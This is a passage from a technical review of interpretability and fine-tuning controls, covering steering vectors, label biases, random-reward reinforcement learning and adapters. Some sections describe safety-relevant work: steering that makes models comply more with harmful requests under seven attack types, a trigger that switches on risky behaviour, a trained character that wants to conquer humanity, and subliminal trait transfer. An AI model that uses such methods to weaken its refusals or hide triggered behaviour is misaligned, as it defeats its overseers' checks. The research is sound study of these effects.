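The vector that appeared to repair the model was the difference in means between successful and failed runs, added at layer 13 while the model wrote its answer. The experimenters added it only to items from the contradiction families, a set-up they call oracle gating. The model then got every contradiction item right, but so would a model steered to write "contradiction" whatever the text, because all these items had that answer. Accuracy on entailment items did not change, but those items never received the vector, so they could not reveal any harm.

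Yuan and Vlachos deliberately used gating as a best case, then removed it. In their protocol, Cross-Rule Transfer, the experimenter finds kinds of item on which the unsteered model is at least 95 per cent accurate, adds the vector to all of these items, and counts how many right answers change to the label the vector was meant to restore. On 500 entailment items, Llama's accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent. The model wrongly answered "contradiction" twice without the vector and 298 times with it.

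Accuracy also collapsed with vectors built in other ways. A vector from principal component analysis lowered it to 44.2 per cent. On a selection of more natural sentence pairs from MNLI, a standard dataset, a vector built from the model's failures there lowered accuracy from at least 95 to 35.4 per cent.

### Why the vector captured the label

A simple model of the activations shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation for item $i$ is

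$$h_i = c_i + y_i\,u$$

where $u$ is the direction that determines the label, $y_i$ is +1 if the model is about to write "contradiction" and −1 if it is about to write "entailment", and $c_i$ is everything else, including any reasoning. With bars for averages over the successes $S$ and the failures $F$, the difference in means is

$$v = (\bar c_S - \bar c_F) + (\bar y_S - \bar y_F)\,u$$

According to the paper's appendix, the successes were 100 contradiction items that the model solved with worked examples in the prompt, and the failures were 100 that it got wrong. Every success therefore ended in "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", so $\bar y_S - \bar y_F$ equals 2, its largest possible value. Any difference in reasoning would be in the first bracket, mixed with whatever the worked examples changed.

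The label term would have been zero if half of each group had ended in each label. But balancing the group of failures would have required many wrong answers of "contradiction", and Llama gave almost none. The same problem arises whenever a model's errors all fall on one label.

Elsewhere, the paper describes the successes as mostly entailment items and the failures as mostly contradiction items. Llama answered "entailment" to both kinds, so the label term would be close to zero for those groups and the explanation would fail. The explanation works only for the groups described in the appendix.

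### Four further controls

Yuan and Vlachos compared the vector with a plain logit bias, which adds 3 to the logit of "contradiction" on every item. They chose 3 to match the shift the vector caused. Adding 3 multiplies the odds of "contradiction" by about 20, enough to change the model's choice wherever it had given "entailment" a probability below about 95 per cent. With gating, the bias also scored 100 per cent.

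On three other reasoning tests of 100 items each, the vector and the bias had identical accuracy. On SpartQA, a test about the positions of objects, accuracy fell from 71 to 29 per cent because every answer changed from "entailment" to "contradiction". On CLUTRR, a test about family relationships, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent even though every answer changed. The exact agreement is less impressive than it looks, since any two interventions that force the same label on every item have the same accuracy.

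The timing of the intervention is better evidence. The model had to write out its reasoning before giving a label. Adding the vector only at the label recovered all the contradiction items, while adding it only during the reasoning recovered none. So the vector could recover these items without changing the written reasoning.

Random vectors of equal length had no effect, so this vector would have passed the usual norm-matched control. But a vector built after shuffling the successes and failures also recovered all the contradiction items. Yuan and Vlachos attribute this to label differences that remained between the shuffled groups. With 100 items in each group, a complete shuffle would typically reduce $\bar y_S - \bar y_F$ from 2 to about 0.14 in either direction. They rescale every vector to the same length, so even this small difference could dominate if activations vary mostly along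 $u$. But about half of all shuffles should then push towards "entailment" and recover nothing. Repeating the shuffle many times would test this explanation.

They also transferred Llama's vector to Qwen-3.5-9B, using a linear map fitted to 1,000 pairs of activations from the two models. Accuracy rose from 6.2 to 96.6 per cent, while a random map left it at 6.2. They take this as a sign that both models represent the labels similarly. But the vector could also transfer if the models shared a representation of contradiction itself, so this control does not show whether the vector represents the labels or contradiction.

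Steering at layer 2 instead of layer 13 raised accuracy only from 63.4 to 78.9 per cent and turned 3,465 right answers into wrong ones. Yuan and Vlachos conclude that the strong effect depends on steering close to the output. But the comparison is uneven, because the late-layer vector needed gating to avoid causing errors, and the early-layer test apparently didn't use gating.

A constant bias does not reproduce every steering result. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) presents a method for correcting classifications of clinical documents and includes a control that shifts the answer by the same amount on every document. The control did more harm than good at every strength tested. When extended to several classes, the method still fixed more answers than it broke, which suggests that its benefit does not come from a fixed preference for one answer.

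### Results that fit less well

In Qwen-3.5-9B, the model's own vector improved accuracy on the entailment items from 45.2 to 74.2 per cent. Qwen had wrongly answered "contradiction" to 270 of the 500 items, and its vector pushed it towards "entailment", which reduced that number to 129. Such a push helps whenever the model wrongly favours another label, so the gain does not show that a repair transferred to the new task. The 95 per cent threshold is meant to exclude such cases, and Yuan and Vlachos offer the result only as a comparison. They also report that gated steering recovered every contradiction item in Qwen, which a push towards "entailment" could not do.

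Steering raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on CLUTRR from 0 to 100 per cent. Without it, the model gave almost no readable labels. Yuan and Vlachos conclude that the vector forced out labels that happened to be right. However, the steered answers included both labels, and forcing a single label could not have made them all correct. The vector may have led the model to output answers it had already computed.

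The evidence on steering strength is also inconsistent. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restored performance on contradiction items without harming performance on entailment items. Their figures for Llama show 100 per cent accuracy on the source benchmark at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and 68.3 per cent at 1.5, the strength they used. If these figures include both kinds of item, the weaker vectors got every item right, which contradicts the claim. If they cover only contradiction items, a preference for the contradiction label would explain the 100 per cent but not the drop at 1.5.

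The benchmark is limited to English sentences generated from templates, with only two possible answers. It also labels "Alice is next to Charlie" as contradicting "Alice is next to Bob" and "Bob is next to Charlie", although three people can all stand next to one another. Such items make up 2,088 of the 4,957 contradictions. The collapse does not depend on them, because Yuan and Vlachos measured it on entailment items. But only one model, with about a billion parameters, went through the full test.

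The protocol's rule for a pass is too lenient on its own, because a vector that did nothing would leave Llama's accuracy at 99.6 per cent and count as a repair. A pass is informative only if the model also gets the contradictions right with the same vector, applied at the same strength and without gating.

A failure shows that the vector has not restored the model's ability to tell the two kinds of item apart, but it does not show what the vector contains. A vector for the idea of contradiction, added to every item, would also make the model report contradictions where there are none. The timing result suggests that the vector represents the label word rather than the idea. Comparing the vector directly with the label's row in the unembedding matrix would help settle this, but Yuan and Vlachos left that to future work.

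### When vectors for different targets overlap

The same uncertainty arises when two vectors built for different targets point in similar directions, or when one changes the behaviour the other was built for. The overlap may be an artifact of the network, such as a dominant coordinate that appears in most vectors computed in it. It could instead be a concept that both targets involve, or an output bias if both vectors promote the same words.

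To interpret the cosine between two steering vectors, we need to know what cosine to expect when their targets are unrelated. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B by subtracting the average activation for unrelated words from each concept's activation. The mean cosine between pairs was 0.032, but the standard deviation was 0.281, about twenty times the value for random vectors with the same number of dimensions. Some of this spread must reflect real similarities, since the concepts fall into 20 categories, but a cosine of 0.3 is unremarkable in that model.

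The opposite mistake is to treat a small number as a sign of independence. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared vectors for three kinds of action: searching, running code and asking the user a question. Cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.324 to 0.643. The paper also took the largest 10 per cent of coordinates in each vector and divided the number shared by all three by the number that appeared in any of them. It interprets the result, 0.042 to 0.068, as little shared structure. But the expected value for three random selections is $0.1^3/(1-0.9^3)$, or about 0.004. The observed overlap is 11 to 18 times as large. Coordinates that are large in almost every vector could produce this overlap, so it doesn't show that the actions share a concept.

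*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses better safeguards. It divides the cosine between text and image vectors by the spread of a baseline, and checks how similar random activations are before and after centring. It also computes each vector twice, once from each half of the examples. The two versions usually had a cosine of at least 0.91, but some image vectors for emotion and spatial relations scored only 0.45 to 0.84. Vectors this noisy can have a low cosine even if their targets share a concept.

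In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the steering vectors for three kinds of prompt cue in Gemma-3 12B had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, while the vector for a fourth kind was unaligned with them. This fourth vector is some evidence that the similarity does not come from an artifact affecting every vector. But these vectors came from different layers. When the paper rebuilt the vectors for all the cues at one layer, using differences in means, their average cosine was 0.88. A single coordinate had inflated the cosines of negation vectors in this model, so the comparison needs repeating without the largest coordinates.

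### Steering that transfers between robot tasks

A high cosine is only indirect evidence of a shared effect. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, tested the effect itself, by applying steering fitted on one robot task to another. Their models turn camera images and an instruction into movements. For each task, they recorded activations from 15 trial runs, some successful and some not, and built a filter called a conceptor for each outcome. With $R$ for the covariance matrix of the activations, the filter is

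$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

The constant $a$ controls how selective it is. In a direction where the activations have variance $\lambda$, the filter multiplies by $\lambda/(\lambda + a^{-2})$, which is close to 1 for large variances and close to 0 for small ones. Miao and colleagues combine the two filters into one, $C_{\text{steer}}$, that keeps directions prominent in successes but not in failures. At each step, the robot's activation becomes

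$$h \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,h + \beta\, C_{\text{steer}}\, h$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. On ten long household tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO, filters fitted separately for each task raised the average success rate of one model from 43 to 80 per cent.

Miao and colleagues then used one task's filter on another task and compared the gain with the overlap between the two tasks' failure conceptors. The correlation was 0.30 across pairs of LIBERO tasks and 0.49 across pairs of tasks from a second benchmark, RoboCasa, so overlap in failures accounts for about 9 and 24 per cent of the variation in gains. Overlap in successes had no clear relationship with the gain. They conclude that tasks share ways of failing, and that a filter that suppresses those failures in one task also suppresses them in another.

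The evidence for this explanation is modest. Miao and colleagues also report that successful activations clustered uniformly across tasks. If overlap in successes hardly differs between pairs of tasks, the missing correlation does not rule out a role for shared success. Some of the reported gains are also impossible given the baselines in the main results. One borrowed filter is reported to have added 67 percentage points to a task that the robot already completed 80 per cent of the time. The transfer tests must have used different baselines or contain an error.

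The transfer could also be a network artifact, if almost any filter of this kind steadied the robot. To test this, the experimenter could randomly relabel the trial runs as successes and failures, then fit filters to those labels. For the robot, the equivalent of an output bias would be a general change in movement, such as slower motion, which the experimenter could measure directly.

### Removing the overlap

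If overlap between two vectors causes one to affect the other's behaviour, removing the overlap should stop the effect. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Couplings* with pairs of behaviours they had deliberately linked. They linked each pair by training Qwen3.5-9B on documents about an invented character with both traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a cheerful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Another loves owls and acacia trees, and a third is interested in quantum physics and wants to conquer humanity. After this training, the model still did not show the second behaviour of any pair.

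Hahm and colleagues then computed a difference in means for the first behaviour, such as preferring owls, and added it to the model. At the best settings, the second behaviour appeared in 60 per cent of responses for owls and acacias, 90 per cent for quantum physics and conquest, and 70 per cent for Ducky. Next, they computed a vector $u$ for the second behaviour and removed it from the first vector, $v$:

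$$v' = v - \frac{u^\top v}{|u|^2}\,u$$

The second behaviour still appeared in up to 70, 80 and 60 per cent of responses, which shows that the effect did not depend on the overlap. Each figure is the highest from a search over 32 layers and several strengths. With ten responses per setting, a change from 60 to 70 per cent is a single response, so the experiment can't show whether the projection weakened the effect slightly.

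The projection makes $v'$ perpendicular to $u$, the direction along which activations differ between responses with and without the second behaviour. But as with parasite features, the direction that separates two classes need not be the one that changes the output. Later layers can also compute the second behaviour from the first. If a model has learned that the owl lover also loves acacias, these layers can infer the love of acacias from the love of owls, even if the two vectors are perpendicular at the layer where the experimenter intervenes.

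The same steering had no effect on the second behaviour in a model that had not been trained on the documents, which is strong evidence against an artifact of the original network. A shared output bias is also unlikely, since "owl" and "acacia" are different answers to different questions. The most likely explanation is an association learned from the documents, which is closest to a shared concept.

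Two steering vectors can overlap, with a positive cosine, and still have opposite effects. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors in attention heads that detect a concept well but suppress it when added. They predicted which vectors would do this by checking whether steering made later heads register the concept more strongly or more weakly. Reversing the vectors they identified improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

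### The shared safety cost of steering

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that steering towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking or self-awareness had the same side effect of making models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of seven kinds of attack rose from 24.5 to 35.0 per cent. For each steering vector, they removed the component along a trained direction $r$ and restored the vector's original length. They trained $r$ to bring back refusals of harmful requests while keeping the intended effect and avoiding refusals of harmless requests. The average attack success rate fell to 15.7 per cent, below the level without steering.

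The directions removed for the three behaviours had pairwise cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 in the three models tested. Li and Kasneci conclude that the damage differs between behaviours but lies in a common subspace. They also averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a vector for sycophancy, or flattering the user, which had not been used to train any of the three. The unmodified sycophancy vector raised attack success by 10.6 points. Removing the average direction reduced the increase to 4.7 points, and removing a direction trained for sycophancy instead brought attack success 5.5 points below the baseline.

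The partial repair is better evidence of a shared component than the cosines are, because it is an effect on a new vector. But it is unclear why the directions share a component, since all of them were trained to restore the same short list of refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", in the first four tokens of a response. Directions trained towards the same words may resemble one another even if the original vectors weaken safety in different ways. To test this, experimenters could train $r$ for random vectors that also weaken refusals. If those directions had similar cosines, we could infer little about the three behaviours from the overlap.

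### Subtracting what targets share

Some methods remove shared components without asking what they are. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start with the average activation for one concept and subtract the mean of the averages for all concepts. They then keep only the part that lies along directions where the target's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. These are the leading eigenvectors of

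$$A_t = S_t - \frac{\rho}{m}\sum_{c \neq t} S_c$$

where $S_c$ measures how far the activations for concept $c$ spread from the common mean, $m$ is the number of other concepts, and $\rho$ sets how strongly the method penalises their variation.

They tested the projection by deliberately introducing a confounder, drawing about 90 per cent of the training examples for ten concepts from a single group of topics. Without the projection, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its AxBench score fell by 46 per cent. With the projection, the cosine was 0.071 and the score fell by 12 per cent, although the method had no information about topics.

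Subtraction works when the other concepts share the unwanted component. In Yuan and Vlachos's case, if "contradiction" is the label for the target and nothing else, the method would keep it as specific to the target. Subtraction can also remove something useful. Joy and excitement presumably share a positive mood, which a vector for joy should contain. A better score after subtraction therefore does not show whether the shared part was an artifact, a concept or an output bias.

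### Measurements that separate the explanations

Multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix can reveal an output bias by showing which words the vector promotes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a measure of this kind predicted which concepts were steerable, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Vectors that look different where the experimenter adds them can also have similar effects at later layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained at most layers of Llama 3.1 8B caused similar average shifts at the last layer. Comparing these shifts as well as the vectors is therefore worthwhile.

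Neither measurement shows whether a vector represents a concept or only biases the output toward certain words, because a vector that represents joy should also promote "happiness". A better test is to isolate the component the vectors share, for example by scaling them to equal length and averaging them, and to add only that component. The experimenter then repeats the test with new answer words that have the same meaning. Comparing the results with those from vectors for unrelated targets helps identify artifacts.

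| What the vectors share | Effect of the shared component alone | Effect with new answer words | Overlap with vectors for unrelated targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact of the network | No more than a matched random direction | No more than a matched random direction | About as high |
| Concept | Changes both behaviours | Carries over to the new words | Low |
| Output bias | Changes both behaviours | Disappears, or the old words return | High only if they promote the same words |

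Changing the answer words had already helped support the price-comparison result in Alpaca. Yuan and Vlachos also tried other labels, including "A" and "B", and found that Llama still missed every contradiction. To find out what their vector contains, they would need to keep the original vector, built with "entailment" and "contradiction", and add it while the model answers with "A" or "B". If Llama kept choosing the letter for entailment, the vector promoted a word. If it switched to the letter for contradiction on every item, the vector carried the idea of contradiction but did not help the model recognise one.

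## Adapters and fine-tuning with random targets

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can raise a score in far more unintended ways than a single steering vector can. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the random-target control to a popular method of fine-tuning models for mathematics. For one family of models, random rewards produced most of the improvement that correct rewards did.

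### Five rewards for the same training

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. The usual algorithm, GRPO, compares answers to the same problem. If answer $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

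Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one.

Shao and colleagues kept the problems and the algorithm the same and changed only the rule for giving rewards. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, after 300 training steps. Before training, its accuracy was 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems.

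| Answers that receive a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the most common of 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a common but wrong attempt | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Answers that put their result in a box, as instructed | 13.8 |

Unlike random rewards, rewards for wrong answers still carry some information. Shao and colleagues point out that many wrong answers are close to the right one, and that the model has to produce a readable result to match them.

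The pattern did not extend to other model families. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models gained little or got worse with spurious ones. The pattern also weakened on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and 10.2 from random ones. On the 2025 AIME, which postdates the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

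### Reasoning in code

An explanation has to cover both what changed in the model and how random rewards could improve it. Shao and colleagues argue that the main change was more frequent use of what they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9 per cent of answers with code and 28.0 per cent of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. If accuracy had stayed the same for answers with code and for those without, this increase would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5 per cent, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

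To test whether the habit of writing code causes the improvement, they made models begin every answer with a sentence saying they would use Python. Without any training, this raised accuracy by 15.0 points in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but lowered it by 21.6 points in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not normally write code for these problems.

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that excluded any answer containing Python. The gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared, as expected if it came from code. But the gain from rewarding wrong answers stayed the same on MATH-500 and shrank only on harder problems, so code cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that training also strengthens other useful behaviors, such as avoiding repetition.

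Part of the gain may come from correcting a poor starting point. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much worse when they wrapped the problem in the official chat format. Much of its apparent improvement only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Shao and colleagues likewise found that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the untrained model's score considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results, and argue that the reported baselines were too low. They think a claim of better reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the untrained model with a good prompt.

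### Clipping as a source of direction

Random rewards should not favour any answer on average, because each advantage is as likely to be positive as negative. Shao and colleagues traced the consistent push to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability moves in one round of training. Write $\rho$ for the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Training maximises the average of

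$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a rewarded token has become 20 per cent more probable, the objective offers nothing for raising it further, and the same applies to a 20 per cent fall in a penalised token.

For a token with a probability of 0.1, the clipping limits are 0.08 and 0.12, so clipping restricts increases and decreases equally. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping restricts only decreases. Random rewards would therefore make likely tokens even more likely and strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

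When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, code reasoning no longer increased and accuracy did not reliably improve. However, runs without clipping varied widely, and some reached high accuracy by chance.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result with the same model. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

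That calculation compares only sizes, which is not enough to dismiss clipping. With random rewards, the ordinary signal points in a random direction at each step and largely cancels out, while a bias adds up. As a rough illustration, $n$ random pushes of size 17 typically sum to about $17\sqrt{n}$, and $n$ constant pushes of size 1 sum to $n$. The two are equal after 289 steps, about the length of Shao and colleagues' runs. Chen and colleagues' training runs are better evidence against clipping than their ratio is.

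### Memorised benchmark problems

Wu and colleagues proposed that random rewards help Qwen models retrieve answers they had memorised before the experiment. They gave each model the first 60 per cent of a problem's text and checked whether it could reproduce the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems and answered 53.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems correctly from the partial text alone. Llama3.1-8B reproduced the rest for 3.8 per cent and answered 2.4 per cent correctly.

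Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards improved accuracy steadily, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. But long arithmetic expressions require a different kind of reasoning from MATH-500 problems, so useful habits might not carry over even if memorisation played no part.

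Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model. During training with wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems and worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. Yan and colleagues then copied activations from the trained model into the original one. Copying feed-forward activations restored much more of the accuracy than copying attention activations, and the effect remained strong up to layer 20 before dropping sharply. They interpret layers 18 to 20 as where the model retrieves a stored answer.

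How they selected examples weakens this interpretation. They classed a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so any other cause of improvement, such as the model switching to code, would put questions in the same group.

The table compares signs of memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the effect of spurious rewards on the same benchmarks. The completion rates come from Wu and colleagues, and the effects from Shao and colleagues or Yan and colleagues.

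| Benchmark | Problems completed word for word | Effect of spurious rewards |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | +21.4 points with random rewards |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | +10.2 points with random rewards |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | −0.4 to +4.5 points across all rewards except correct ones |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | Small gain |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | Among the largest gains |

The first four rows fit contamination well, but MinervaMath does not. Yan and colleagues analysed it as a contaminated benchmark because its scores rose so much, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the wording of hardly any of its problems. The model might have memorised the answers without the wording, or the gain might have another cause. On LiveMathBench, scores on the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which Yan and colleagues attribute to better formatting and existing ability.

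### Gains on problems no model has seen

Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that strong models benefit because random rewards harm them less. Suppose that $n_c$ of a model's $G$ answers to a problem are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, accurate rewards would give the correct answers a total advantage of $n_c(1 - n_c/G)$. The expected loss from using random rewards instead is

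$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the expected loss of advantage is 4 if half are correct and 0.9 if 15 are. The smaller loss when most answers are correct helps explain why training is steadier for strong models. But the expected loss equals the whole advantage that accurate rewards would have given, so on average nothing pushes the model towards correct answers, and the formula does not explain an improvement.

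Chen and colleagues report that random rewards also improved a strong Llama model that had been trained to imitate a better reasoner. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, before training collapsed. The effect is therefore not confined to Qwen. It could still involve contamination, because Chen and colleagues state that both the original Llama and the better reasoner show signs of exposure to MATH-500.

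In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic word problems to avoid memorised answers. They used OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published snapshots taken throughout its training. At the end of pre-training, which uses mostly general web text, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Soon after the start of mid-training, which uses more selective and task-focused data, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended with accuracies between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. Across twelve mid-training snapshots, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. This instability might partly explain why Shao and colleagues saw no gain in OLMo2-7B.

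A second experiment used LoRA adapters to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it was trained on. Mao and colleagues collected one set of answers from a snapshot at the end of pre-training and another from a snapshot early in mid-training, and assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both snapshots on each set, using the same rewards and the same starting adapter weights.

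| Snapshot that wrote the answers | Snapshot trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

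The later snapshot gained more from either set, so the quality of the answers cannot explain the whole effect, but Chen and colleagues' account would require it to. The average gains are better evidence than the best runs, because picking the best of 16 runs by test accuracy uses the correct answers.

Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent in one of 32 runs with random rewards. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The training prompts contained no problem to solve, so training in that run must have improved some general way of responding to such instructions. Mao and colleagues see random-reward training as a measure of what a model could learn without being told which answers are right,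 but concede that it may only make the model express existing abilities more reliably.

### Narrower claims about reward methods

*Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, called the explanation an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also partly compatible, since clipping and chance concern how noise can change a model, and code, formatting and memorised answers are things that noise can bring out. Contamination probably contributes to the gains on MATH-500, but it cannot explain the gains on newly generated problems.

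Random rewards also raise Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500, so an improvement there is weak evidence that a new reward teaches reasoning, whatever the mechanism. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own most common answer and another that trains on a single labelled example. Both worked on Qwen models but usually failed on others. Training on a single example added 26.0 points in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only 4.6 more than random rewards. As with selectivity, this difference does not isolate what the label contributed.

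The first version of *Spurious Rewards* suggested that training brought out useful reasoning learned in pre-training, by an unknown mechanism. The February 2026 revision names clipping as a mechanism and states that gains from random rewards need not reflect a genuine improvement in capability. A summary of the conference version recommends spurious rewards as a standard diagnostic control, alongside tests on several model families.

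### Adapters that act like steering vectors

Random rewards can bring out a habit that a short prompt would also produce, which suggests fine-tuning sometimes makes a very simple change. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found such a change where fine-tuning seemed to have taught a model something sophisticated. In one task, the model learns the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, then must name the hidden city and answer questions about it. In another, the model repeatedly chooses the risky option in training, then must describe its own attitude to risk.

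They trained adapters of rank 64 on Gemma 3 12B. An adapter's contribution, $BAx$, can differ from token to token. Wang and colleagues recorded what the adapter added at 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In almost every pair, the cosine between the two additions was close to 1 in absolute value. The adapter was therefore moving activations along one line:

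$$BAx \approx c(x)\,u$$

where $u$ is a fixed direction and $c(x)$ is a number that depends on the token. Because they ignored the sign of the cosine, this test alone does not show that $c(x)$ is constant, or even always positive.

In a second test, which comes closer to that claim, the researchers averaged the additions and used the result as an ordinary steering vector. On a task about unnamed mathematical functions, this vector worked about as well as the adapter in early layers, though less consistently. Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or beat the adapters on every task except one, in which a trigger in the prompt determines whether the model takes risks.

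On that task, a vector added to every prompt made the model risky only when the trigger was present. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so its effect depends on the trigger. This vector and the corresponding adapter were almost perfect on new examples of the training task, but both failed when the model had to report that it had a trigger. Doing well on the training task did not mean that the model had acquired the knowledge the researchers were looking for.

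### Different vectors for the same behaviour

Each hidden city or function has an obvious vector that training might be expected to find. To make "City 12345" mean London, one could add the difference in means between "London" and the code name. Wang and colleagues computed such vectors, which worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to them. On the functions task, a trained vector was no closer to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Vectors from five training runs with different random seeds also had low cosine similarity to one another.

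Leftovers from the starting point could explain some of this disagreement. Suppose that only the component along a unit vector $g$ affects the behaviour. Training starts from a random vector of length $\ell$, which is nearly perpendicular to $g$, and moves it a distance $t$ along $g$. Two such runs end with a cosine of about

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2 + \ell^2}$$

This is 0.5 if $t$ equals $\ell$ and 0.2 if $t$ is half of $\ell$, even though both vectors work exactly the same way. Subtracting the starting vector from each result before comparing them would show whether this is the cause.

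In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched for different solutions. They froze a model and trained one vector per layer to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning. On most tasks, these vectors recovered over 85 per cent of the improvement. They then trained a second set of vectors perpendicular to the first, a third set perpendicular to both, and so on, and tested each set alone. On a science benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached 67.5 per cent accuracy with the first set and 62.0 per cent with the eighth.

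The first set is therefore not the only direction for scientific reasoning in that model, since perpendicular vectors do nearly as well. Eight solutions also don't prove that the model has eight separate mechanisms, because they could all act through one shared direction, given by a unit vector $g$. The squared cosines between $g$ and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, and eight such vectors can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.35, with $g$. If each is about 2.8 times as long as a vector that points exactly along $g$, it pushes as far in that direction as that vector does.

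Cai and colleagues also found more agreement than Wang and colleagues did. When they changed how they trained the model that the vectors imitate, or which model wrote the training texts, corresponding vectors remained similar. Their vectors had to work at every token and reproduce a broad improvement, whereas the hidden-city vectors acted only on a code name, which may have left training more room to vary. Agreement between runs shows that the training procedure is reproducible, but it doesn't show what the vector represents, because training could find the same shortcut each time.

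### A steering vector that imitates a random network

A harder test for a trained vector is a target that the model cannot represent. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) generated a small neural network that has 420 random weights and turns four numbers into four others. They asked the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to predict the network's outputs for integers between −50 and 50. Before training, only 0.1 per cent of the model's answers even consisted of four integers.

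They trained a steering vector on examples of the task and added it at the last token of the prompt in layer 14. They compared the vector with an adapter trained without any examples of the task. They had trained the adapter to imitate a "teacher", a second copy of the language model that had learned the random network from 50,000 examples. The adapter's training data contained only the teacher's word lists and its answers to general instructions, with all digits removed. Learning a trait from unrelated text like this is called subliminal learning.

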